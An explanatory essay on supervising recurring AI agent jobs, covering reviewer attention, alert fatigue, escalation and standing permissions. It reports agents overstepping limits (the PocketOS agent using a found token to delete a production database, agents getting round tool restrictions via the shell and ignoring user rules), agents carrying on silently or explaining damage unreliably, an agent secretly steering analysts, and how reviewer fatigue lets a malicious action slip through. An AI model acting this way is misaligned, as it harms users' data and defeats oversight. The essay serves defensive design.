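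Self-rated thoroughness was more informative than confidence, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed. They may simply have known when they were making an effort.

Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they dealt with the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They spent a larger share of that time without typing, which fits with reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure, so these results give little support for using sensors to detect inattentive reviewers.

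### How far a coding task resembles a daily report

In each of these situations, a person receives a finished, plausible result that has passed the automatic checks, and must decide whether to look further.

The programmers' job was easier in other ways: they had testing tools and written requirements, and two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault. Someone who reads a digest on a phone before a meeting has none of these tools, and may see one wrong digest in 50. I expect that person to catch fewer isolated errors than the programmers did.

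But a recurring report gives its reader repeated chances to catch an error, which the programmers didn't get. If a renamed field makes every digest wrong and the reader has a 40% chance of noticing each morning, the chance of noticing by the fifth morning is 1 - 0.6^5, or about 92%. This assumes that each morning's chance is independent of the others, which is doubtful, because someone who has accepted a report's format once will probably accept it again. The weekly review made of leftover headings kept arriving for weeks in Wu's system.

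A person can say "this digest looks shallow" without checking any facts. Remarks like this exposed failures in Wu's system, and those failures are closer to the experiment's visible failures than to its silent defects. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. People notice when a report is missing or looks odd, but there is much less reason to think they notice a wrong number in a report that looks normal.

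### When the report also makes an argument

A digest often includes an interpretation of its numbers. It might add that most of the urgent tickets come from one failed login service, so the others can wait. The reader then has to check that reasoning as well as the count.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. At four points in the analysis there were two reasonable methods, and the researchers had secretly instructed the agent to favour one, chosen at random. The analysts went with the favoured method 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected without any influence.

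Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, adds that some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued its case. When the agent favoured the other option, they switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. After the task, 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

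Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. The trial therefore measures the agent's influence, not how many errors the analysts would have missed. That influence was weaker on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended this, compared with 36% otherwise. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, this effect did not reach conventional statistical significance in the main model.

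The researchers think the effect was weaker because the final recommendation was tied more closely to the numerical results and a set threshold. This is a good reason to decide in advance that the engineer will be paged at ten tickets, so that the digest's wording has less influence on the decision.

TecnoAndroid also describes research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. They chose that option much less often when they saw a wrong suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the size of the effect may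 not carry over to someone reading about their own team's tickets.

### What happens as people come to trust an agent

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper on automated industrial processes, *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to supervise it and step in when it fails. But doing the routine work also kept that person in practice and aware of what was going on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that as the system becomes more capable, the person becomes less prepared to step in when it fails.

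Later research also described complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote about the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people who no longer take part in a process understand its state less well and intervene less effectively. An engineer who used to count the tickets by hand would have known that four was unusually low for a Monday, but may no longer know this after six months of reading digests.

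Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of complacency on a much shorter timescale. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with people relaxing after a single success.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often,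 in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

People may interrupt more because they have learned to supervise better. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, and so has little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets harmless actions through and steps in when something looks wrong. If so, the extra interruptions show that the user is still watching.

The data could also mean that users grow complacent with experience. Experienced users look at fewer individual actions, and nobody knows how many of the 91% of turns they left alone contained a mistake. Settling this would require an independent record of which turns went wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure is ambiguous for the same reason, although Anthropic also says that people stop paying close attention after many requests.

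The rise in automatic approval may also have more mundane explanations. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. According to the copy of the study in The Greek Courier (2026), the approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

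The figures come from interactive sessions with the company's own product, where a person can interrupt, whereas no one is present to interrupt an unattended run. Anthropic has also changed the product since. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that approvals are handled automatically by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. I think the study is useful here mainly because it shows that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, so a test of a new reader is weak evidence of how the same reader will perform a year later.

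### Which remedies have been tested?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should design for the limits of human attention, and they list many ways to do it. They didn't test these remedies in their position paper, but other research supports some of them. The clearest case is the "cognitive forcing function", which makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them record their own first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI.

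| Remedy | On the ticket digest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own view first | The engineer guesses the count before opening the digest | Tested: forcing functions reduced overreliance in other AI-assisted decisions |
| Automatic checks before human review | The harness tests whether the counts add up | Tested on agents' output by Dip and colleagues and by Dubey |
| Planted errors | The harness occasionally posts a wrong count to see who objects | Used by Dissanayake and colleagues to measure detection, not as a remedy |
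| Tracking review time | The team watches whether reading time falls | Indirect: people spent longer on defects they fixed |
| Regular practice without AI | Someone counts the tickets by hand once a month | Indirect: more skilled programmers fixed more defects |
| Breaks and rotation | A different person checks the digests each week | Borrowed from work on fatigue, with no new test |
| Tracking requests for evidence | The team watches whether readers open the source when the count is high | New proposal, with no test reported |

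The tested remedies have limits. Analysts in Anthropic's trial often gave up a preference they had already stated, so people who write down a guess may still abandon it. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so an engineer who has to enter a guess every morning may soon type any number to get to the digest.

Planted errors seem more promising to me. Participants in the coding experiment did much better after seeing what they had missed, although practice and a suspicion of trick questions could also explain the improvement. A team that plants a false count in a report has to keep it out of the paging tool and correct it promptly if nobody objects. A separate test channel would be safer, but people would know they were being tested.

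Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking readers is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Tracking also gives people a reason to leave the digest open without reading it.

### How much a sample of reports can show

Suppose 2% of digests are wrong and a person checks 30 of them. Even if they recognize every error they see, they have only about a 45% chance (1 - 0.98^30) of finding at least one.

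Readers miss some errors. If a share *p* of the digests contains an error and the reader catches a share *d* of those errors, the chance of catching at least one in *n* digests is 1 - (1 - *pd*)^*n*.

| Reader | Chance of finding an error in 30 digests | Digests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Spots every error | 45% | about 150 |
| Spots half | 26% | about 300 |
| Spots 39%, as in the coding experiment | 21% | about 380 |

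For a daily digest, these totals mean five months, ten months and just over a year of checking every single one.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 3% of digests contained an error, a run of 100 without one would still happen about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). So someone who has carefully checked 100 digests and found no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 3%, or below about 6% if they spot only half the errors.

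All of this assumes errors occur at random, as when a model occasionally miscounts. If the cause is a renamed field, one careful comparison with the database is enough to find the error. It makes sense to check a digest soon after any change to the model, the prompt or the data source, and to spread the other checks over the year.

It also matters which runs the owner samples. At an error rate of 2%, a job that runs every half hour has about seven wrong runs a week. An owner who reads only the alerts can find false alarms but not errors that raised no alert. To find those, the owner also has to open the records of some runs that reported nothing.

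### What a checkable report shows

"There are 14 urgent tickets this morning" gives the reader nothing to check. A better digest might read:

> Of the 120 open tickets, 14 are urgent. Yesterday, 11 of 112 were.
> The count comes from the support database and includes tickets with the priority field set to "urgent" (link to the list).
> The data was read at 07:02, and the newest ticket is from 06:48.
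> All 120 records were received, and the 14 urgent and 106 other tickets add up to that total.
> No checks failed.
> The workflow did not check for urgent tickets with the wrong priority.

Each line helps readers catch a different error. The link lets a reader start from the source, and a support worker who knows the team stopped using the field would notice its name. The times show when data is old, and the record count shows when the database cut a list short. Yesterday's figures help a reader who has forgotten what is normal.

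If a check fails, the report's first line should change. "Urgent count withheld: the two groups add up to 240, but only 120 tickets are open" is much harder to miss than the usual headline with a warning underneath.

The harness should write the source lines from its own records, because a model can produce a convincing source line without having used the source. A model did this in Wu's system when the evening digest announced a release that never happened.

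Extra detail can also make people trust a report without checking it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. One programmer in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues reported assuming the solution was correct when the tests passed. "Failed checks: none" could easily have the same effect, so the digest also needs the line about what nobody checked. The researchers similarly suggest that coding agents could explain what a passing test establishes and which requirements it leaves untested.

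Statements that aren't numbers need a different kind of label. Wu's system rates every source's credibility on a five-level scale before passing it to the model. In the jobs most prone to fabrication, the prompt also requires the model to mark each claim that connects different fields as strong evidence or a weak association. Wu reports that in one job the targeted patterns, such as long chains of supposed causes, fell by 53–92%, while marked claims rose from none to about nine a day. The model therefore changed how it wrote, but these results don't show whether its claims became more accurate, and the model can also mislabel its claims.

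### A weekly reading session

Wu spends 30 minutes a week reading, and reports that these sessions kept finding more silent failures than the automatic checks did. Wu looks at how many alerts are noise, how late messages arrive, how much information they contain, and how good the responses are. Coding is banned during the sessions, presumably to keep Wu from spending the time fixing the first fault.

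Even if only half of the system's 40 or so jobs send messages, Wu has about 90 seconds a week to review each job's output. That is enough time to notice that a digest is thin or late, but rarely enough to verify a number. Accuracy isn't a separate item on the list, though the quality of responses could include it.

A team with a single ticket digest could do more in the same time. Someone who handles tickets would first read the week's seven digests in a row, which can reveal patterns that are hard to see one morning at a time, such as the same count three days running. They would then pick two digests at random, look at the database as it stood when each was written, and check the digest against it. If some runs post nothing, the sample should include one or two of those.

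The reader should record how many digests they checked as well as how many were wrong, because a list of errors alone doesn't give an error rate. At two a week, checking 100 digests takes about a year, and even if none were wrong, the true rate could still be roughly one wrong digest a month.

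## When should the system interrupt a person?

A weekly reading session finds a wrong digest days after it went out. Some problems can't wait that long, so the harness also has to decide after each run whether to interrupt somebody. It can make two kinds of mistake. In a missed alarm, it stays quiet when something is wrong, for example by not paging the engineer when fourteen tickets are urgent. In a false alarm, it interrupts someone when nothing is wrong, for example by waking the engineer because the database was slow for ten seconds.

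Reducing false alarms usually makes late or missed alerts more likely, and vice versa. A harness that pages an engineer after a single failed query reports an outage quickly but also wakes them for every brief network fault. Waiting for three failures in a row avoids many of these false alarms but delays the report of a real outage. The right setting depends on how much harm each mistake does and how rare real faults are.

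### Why good checks produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a job has run 10,000 times and 50 runs were faulty. A check catches 95% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, so it raises about 47 true alarms (50 × 0.95) and about 100 false ones (9,950 × 0.01). The check classifies about 99% of runs correctly, but only about a third of its alarms are real because there are 199 sound runs for every faulty one.

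If a share *p* of runs is faulty, and the check flags a share *d* of the faulty runs and a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 - *p*)*f*). When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the check is accurate. Security teams have known about this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with formalizing it as the base-rate fallacy and describes it as still a main cause of alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows from too many warnings.

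The formula also shows which improvements are worth making.

| The check | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 47 | 100 | 32% |
| Catches every fault | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Flags 0.1% of sound runs instead of 1% | 47 | 10 | 83% |
| Has to fail twice before anyone hears of it | 45 | 1 | 98% |

Cutting false alarms changes the share a lot, but catching more faults hardly changes it. Repeating a failed check takes very little extra work, but the figures in the last row are only right if the two attempts fail independently. A brief network fault will probably be gone by the second attempt, whereas tickets with a blank priority field will make the count wrong both times.

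A job that runs every half hour takes seven months to reach 10,000 runs, so 147 alarms come to about five a week, which one person can handle. A team with 40 such jobs would get about 28 alarms a day, 19 of them false.

Alarms can be worth sending even if most of them are false. If a missed fault leaves customers without help for an hour and a false alarm takes five minutes to dismiss, two false alarms for each real one waste only ten minutes. But this assumes that the person examines the 28th alarm of the day as carefully as the first.

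### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. It models approval requests from coding agents, which draw on the same human attention as alarms. A guard program scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard sends the rest to a human reviewer.

The reviewer's reliability is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It depends on how many requests the reviewer has already had:

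reliability at request *n* = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, *n* - *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests up to which they catch every dangerous action. After that, their reliability falls by 0.02 with each request until it reaches 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the 45th request is 20 past capacity, so the reviewer's reliability is 0.6. From the 65th request on, the reviewer misses four in five dangerous actions.

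Turan applied this to 125 actions, 83 of them labelled as needing approval or a block, and varied the guard's threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through itself, while one that escalates everything wears out the reviewer before many of the dangerous actions arrive. The safest escalation rate is in between, at 64%, which still sends the reviewer 80 requests, far more than the capacity of 25. The rate is that high because this guard is poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, so letting it decide more cases itself is also risky.

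In Turan's simulation, the same formula shows how an attacker could get a malicious action approved by hiding it behind harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests, so the malicious one comes 45th and has a 40% chance of approval. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts making mistakes.

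Turan simulated the reviewers in this experiment and assumed they would tire. Turan says the main result follows directly from that assumption. One author labelled all 125 actions, which Turan chose for their difficulty. The result also depends on the order of the actions. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue, escalating everything at a capacity of 25 would let through about 52%, not 57%. The formula has no term for rest, so it might describe a reviewer on one long shift, but not someone who gets the same 125 requests over four months.

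Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, and admits that this is optimistic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no background in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people, who had to approve or deny every action, approved 40% of those seven. Turan's reviewer would have approved none of them, because 18 requests is below the reviewer's capacity of 25.

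Some of those approvals were harmless. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group still approved 32%, including purchases and reading private messages. Yan's results don't show that more requests lead to worse decisions, since this group got the most requests and also blocked the most. But the session took about 11 minutes and didn't test fatigue.

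### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts people. When a doctor opens a patient's record or orders a drug, the system may warn of an interaction or recommend a test, and the doctor can accept or dismiss the warning.

The most detailed evidence is fairly old. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care over three and a half years. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

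If each additional reminder did cut the acceptance rate by 30%, the number accepted per visit would rise up to about three reminders and then fall. That resembles Turan's curve, in which oversight helps up to a point and then does harm. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than adding reminders and measuring the effect. Clinicians who get many reminders may get more pointless ones and be right to dismiss them.

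Two other results fit the model less well. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time as people got used to them. So the number and repetition of alerts seem to matter more than general tiredness from work.

More recent studies have similar findings but provide weaker evidence. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, examined 66,634 alerts that advised clinicians to reduce diabetes medication in patients aged 75 or over. Each additional alert in the same visit was associated with roughly half the odds that the clinician acted on the advice. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and clinicians acted in only 54 of 39,654 visits.

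The clinicians' comments suggest that fatigue wasn't the main problem. In 308 comments, the clinician disagreed with the advice, and in 125 the clinician said a colleague was responsible for the patient's diabetes care. A dismissed alert is therefore poor evidence of inattention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review, makes the same point and lists good reasons to override an alert, such as a duplicate or a known exception.

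Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and of these, 81% considered the alerts excessive and 55% sometimes dismissed them unread. The hospital then removed two types of alert, about 13,000 a month. One had told doctors that they were prescribing a "powerful drug", and such prescriptions didn't increase without it. The other had discouraged prescriptions for seven or more drugs, and these rose by about half a percentage point. The team saw no resulting harm to patients. The alerts were removed so that doctors would pay more attention to the remaining ones, but the team didn't measure whether they did.

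Together, these studies support the downward slope in Turan's model. They don't support the level stretch before it, because none looked for an alert volume that people can handle without loss. They also didn't compare how much harm gets through at different volumes.

Too many requests can also lead people to turn them off, which the model does not account for. A reviewer who does this has a reliability of zero from the first request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

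### Page, message, summary or log

Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that an alert should interrupt them only as much as its importance justifies. Their opinion is untested, but it suits recurring jobs because most of what these jobs detect doesn't need immediate attention. A team can therefore reserve the strongest interruption for the few cases that do.

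| Level | When to use it | On the ticket job |
|---|---|---|
| Page | Someone has to act within minutes | More than ten tickets are urgent, or no verified digest has arrived by 07:20 |
| Message | Someone has to act today | The login to the ticket database expires tomorrow |
| Daily summary | Someone should know, but can't or needn't do anything yet | The run took 15 minutes instead of the usual 4 to 11 |
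| Log entry | It would matter only in a later investigation | The run finished and passed every check |

The alert level should depend on how soon someone has to act and whether the person who gets the alert can do anything about the problem. People who got the diabetes alerts often couldn't. Similarly, paging an engineer about an expired database login is no use if they aren't allowed to renew it.

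Whether to interrupt someone also depends on how reliable the check is. If counts that must add up don't, that is strong evidence of a problem and can justify a page. An LLM judge's warning about odd wording in a digest belongs in the summary, because most of the judge's warnings will be false. The harness should use fixed rules to set the urgency of each alert, because a model might rate the same problem differently from one day to the next.

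### Repeated alarms

If someone renames the "urgent" field, a job that runs every half hour fails its check 48 times a day. All 48 alarms have the same cause, and the first contains everything the engineer needs to know. The harness should keep one open alarm for each combination of job and failed check, and update its failure count and the time of the latest failure. It should notify people again only when the problem gets worse, remains unfixed after a set time, or is resolved.

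Several jobs can also fail for one reason. If ten jobs depend on a login that expires, one alarm that lists all ten is much easier to act on than ten alarms. But grouping too broadly hides new faults. If the harness filed every failure of the ticket job under one alarm, a database outage on Wednesday would only raise the count on an alarm the engineer saw on Monday.

The hospital evidence gives some support to grouping, because acceptance fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

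### Quiet hours

During quiet hours, the system should hold messages and deliver them all together in the morning. Pages have to be exempt. The owner should test the exemption by sending a real page at night, because a filter in Wu's system muted even the emergency channel.

The harness also has to consider what will happen before the quiet hours end. Suppose they last from 22:00 to 08:00, and at 22:30 the harness finds that the database login expires at 06:00. In the afternoon, it would send a message. At night, that message would wait until 08:00, an hour after the 07:00 digest had failed. A simple rule is to send an alert at once if the deadline for acting falls within the quiet hours.

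Timing also matters during the day. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. People will probably respond better to a request to renew a login at the start of the working day than in the middle of an outage.

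### "Ran, nothing found"

Some jobs discard the model's reply when there is nothing to report, so their owners hear nothing for weeks. If a job that runs every half hour sent a message after each run, it would produce 48 notices a day that nobody reads. A good compromise is one line in the daily summary, such as "Inbox monitor: 48 of 48 runs finished, 212 emails read, no alerts."

The check-in signal already raises an alarm if the runs stop. This line lets a person see whether the job is still reading the right data. If the number of emails drops from 212 to 0, the job may be reading an empty folder, even though every run finished and checked in. The line should contain a number that normally changes from day to day, because "All systems normal" looks the same whether the job works or not.

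All the jobs should share one summary. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, a study of messages sent to health professionals, each additional message per week was associated with 41% lower odds that a recipient could recall a message's content. This suggests that ten daily notices from ten jobs would get much less attention than one notice with ten lines.

### When nobody answers

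If nobody confirms a page, the harness should contact someone else. For the missing digest, it could text the engineer at 07:20, call a second person at 07:30 and call the team lead at 07:40. If each answers within ten minutes 80% of the time, the chance that at least one does is 99%. The real chance will be lower when they share a reason for not answering, such as a public holiday. The engineer should confirm by pressing a button or replying, because the text may have been delivered to a phone in another room.

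An approval request needs a different rule, because a harness that treats silence as consent will act without anyone's approval. Glean, which sells AI tools for the workplace, publishes instructions for building an on-call assistant that sends a proposal to another person if nobody approves it in time. The assistant records the escalation and never approves the proposal automatically. That is the right default for any action that is hard to undo. Holding a refund until 09:00 does little harm, but money sent to the wrong customer may be impossible to recover.

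A held request can also go out of date. If a server gets stuck at 02:00 and a person approves a restart at 08:00, the restart could interrupt a server that has since recovered. Each request should expire, and the harness should check that the problem still exists before it acts on a late approval.

The wording of an approval prompt also affects the answer. In 31 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do. "Run python3 setup.py?" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. "Restart the ticket database? Customers will be unable to open tickets for about a minute" tells the engineer what approving the action would do.

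### Should an AI see the alerts first?

All these measures ration human attention. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that this is no longer necessary. Engineers set alert thresholds cautiously because each page interrupts someone's evening. If an AI agent reads the alerts first, a team can set up far more of them, including alerts for weak signals such as a slight rise in response times. The agent closes false alarms and records why, investigates real ones, and fixes what it can. It pages a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected.

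Boris Tane is building a product for this purpose, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he proposes a test that any team can run. The team chooses its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access to the logs and metrics, and has it post its analysis before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers concluded something the agent hadn't.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to handle many incidents successfully. When an incident is too complex for an agent, Tane assumes that the agent will call a person, but Hochstein fears that it will first try several repairs and make things worse. The engineers who arrive later would have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed since, possibly while the agents are still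 making changes. Hochstein compares this with air accidents in which automation behaved in ways the pilots didn't expect. He also cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways people don't foresee.

The two disagree mainly about whether an agent can recognize that a problem is beyond it. Hochstein's objection is strong against agents that change things, but it barely applies to an agent that can only read and report. A compromise is therefore possible, and some practitioners already favour one. Slides from a 2025 conference of USENIX, an association for computing specialists, describe an on-call assistant that is read-only by default. Any change needs a preview, a reason, a link to a ticket and a person's confirmation.

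A read-only agent can still do harm by closing a real alarm. If an agent closes 90% of the false alarms among the 147 in the earlier example, but also 5% of the real ones, people see about 55 alarms, of which 45 are real. That is much better for whoever is on call, but the number of missed faults doubles, from between two and three to about five. The agent also writes an explanation of why nothing is wrong for each fault it dismisses, and that explanation may be very convincing. If the team follows Tane's advice and generates ten times as many alerts, and all the extra ones are false, the agent will pass about 140 false alarms to people, more than the 100 they had at the start.

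Tane's two-week test might not reveal this. The noisiest alert is usually noisy because it is nearly always false, so an agent that called everything a false alarm would score well. If the alert goes off 40 times and each alarm has a 2% chance of being real, there is a 45% chance that the two weeks contain no real fault. Engineers who read the agent's analysis first are also likely to adopt it, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial often did. The test would be more informative if the engineers wrote down their own conclusion first and the team planted a few real faults.

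Evidence from actual use is limited. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude has been the first responder for several months when the company's automated system for testing and releasing code fails, and that it wrote the first situation report, typically within 15 minutes, in every recent incident that had such a report. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it covers how quickly Claude responded but not how often its first analysis was right.

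On the ticket job, an agent could investigate alarms without delaying or blocking them. When the 07:20 alarm goes off, the harness texts the engineer at once, and the agent adds what it finds a few minutes later. The engineer still gets the text even if the agent is wrong, or is down because it uses the same model provider as the failed digest. For less urgent alerts, the agent could investigate first, with a time limit after which the alert reaches a person anyway. Someone should also review a random sample of the alerts the agent closed.

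## What should a run be allowed to do with no one present?

Standing permission is access that an owner grants once and that every later run can use without further approval. The ticket digest needs some because nobody is at work at 07:00 to approve a database query. Whoever sets up the job decides in a few minutes what hundreds of runs may do, including runs under conditions very different from those in the test.

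Products usually offer three settings for an action. In Claude's apps, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, these are "always allow", "needs approval" and "block", so a user can let Claude read a calendar but have it ask before sending an invitation. With no one present, "needs approval" makes the run wait, which for a morning digest has much the same effect as "block".

The owner of an Anthropic cloud task doesn't choose a permission mode. What the task can reach depends on the repositories, network settings and connectors the owner selects. By default, a new task includes every service connected to the owner's account at the time, and the model can write to those services as well as read from them. Someone whose email, calendar and accounting software are connected gives the ticket digest access to all three unless they remove those connectors. The default network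 settings let a run reach only a list of common development sites, but connector traffic goes through Anthropic's own servers and bypasses the list.

A run also acts under its owner's name, so a wrong digest in Slack looks like a message from the person who set up the job. Anthropic limits what the saved prompt can authorise. The model treats the prompt as an assignment, but the prompt can't count as consent to a particular action during the run, so writing "I approve all emails to customers" into it doesn't replace an approval.

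### How delay and repetition enlarge a mistake

Suppose a job tidies the ticket database every half hour and wrongly closes five tickets each time. The team leaves at 18:00 on Friday and comes back at 08:00 on Monday. In those 62 hours the job runs 124 times and closes up to 620 tickets:

mistakes = mistakes per run × runs per hour × hours until someone stops the job

A person doing the same work by hand would probably have noticed after the first few.

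Repetition doesn't always add harm. If the job picks the same five tickets every time, they are already closed by the second run. The harm grows when each run acts on new items, or when the repetition is itself the problem, as when one customer gets 124 copies of an email.

A cap of ten closures a day would cut the weekend's total from 620 to 40, because the cap resets three times before Monday morning. If the job instead stayed off after reaching the cap until a person turned it back on, the total would be ten, which makes this the better design for anything that does lasting damage.

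Caps don't help when a single action does all the damage.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. This was the live database that its customers depend on. Most of what is known comes from a post by the founder, Jer Crane, which Information Age and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reported. Neither described this as a scheduled run, but the deletion took nine seconds, too short for most people to step in even if they are watching.

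The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it. It found an access token unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That volume held the production data. Crane believed the recent backups were on it too, and the newest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old.

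When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It may have, but a model can write a convincing account of its own mistake even when the account is wrong.

Critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Railway's account partly supports both sides. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token covered everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project, but he concedes that its interface didn't make the choice obvious. Any credential that a scheduled run can read is therefore part of its standing permission, even if nobody meant to grant it.

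Railway recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway knew about this difference. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

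Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions made through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). This would have reduced the PocketOS deletion to a brief outage, because somebody noticed it quickly. It helps less with unattended jobs, because an undo period has to be longer than the longest time that nobody checks, and 48 hours is shorter than a weekend. A deletion at 18:00 on Friday becomes final at 18:00 on Sunday, 14 hours before anyone is back at work.

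### Written rules and enforced limits

Crane said that his project's settings included explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. In 56 of the 290 public reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the model likewise failed to follow a user's instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes the instruction was no longer in the text the model could see, as happened with Summer Yue's request to confirm first.

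Filters on commands worked little better. In 77 reports, the agent used the command line to get around a restriction on its other tools. For instance, an agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could print the same file with `cat`. Blocking one delete command leaves many other ways to delete a file, including a line of Python.

Of these reports, 40% of those with a known outcome involved data that nobody could fully recover. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. People mostly post about failures that cause harm, so these percentages don't apply to agent mistakes in general, but they suggest that an owner shouldn't count on the agent to report the damage.

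A limit works better when it is enforced where the action takes effect. If the ticket job's database login has no right to delete, the database will refuse a deletion however the model phrases the request. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and reached no overall verdict, but in one run a gate outside the model blocked a destructive request seven times while the agent tried one credential after another.

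The study of file damage concludes that fixed rules suit coding agents poorly, because nobody can predict which files a new task will need. But a recurring job does roughly the same thing every day, so its owner can find out what it needs and remove its access to everything else.

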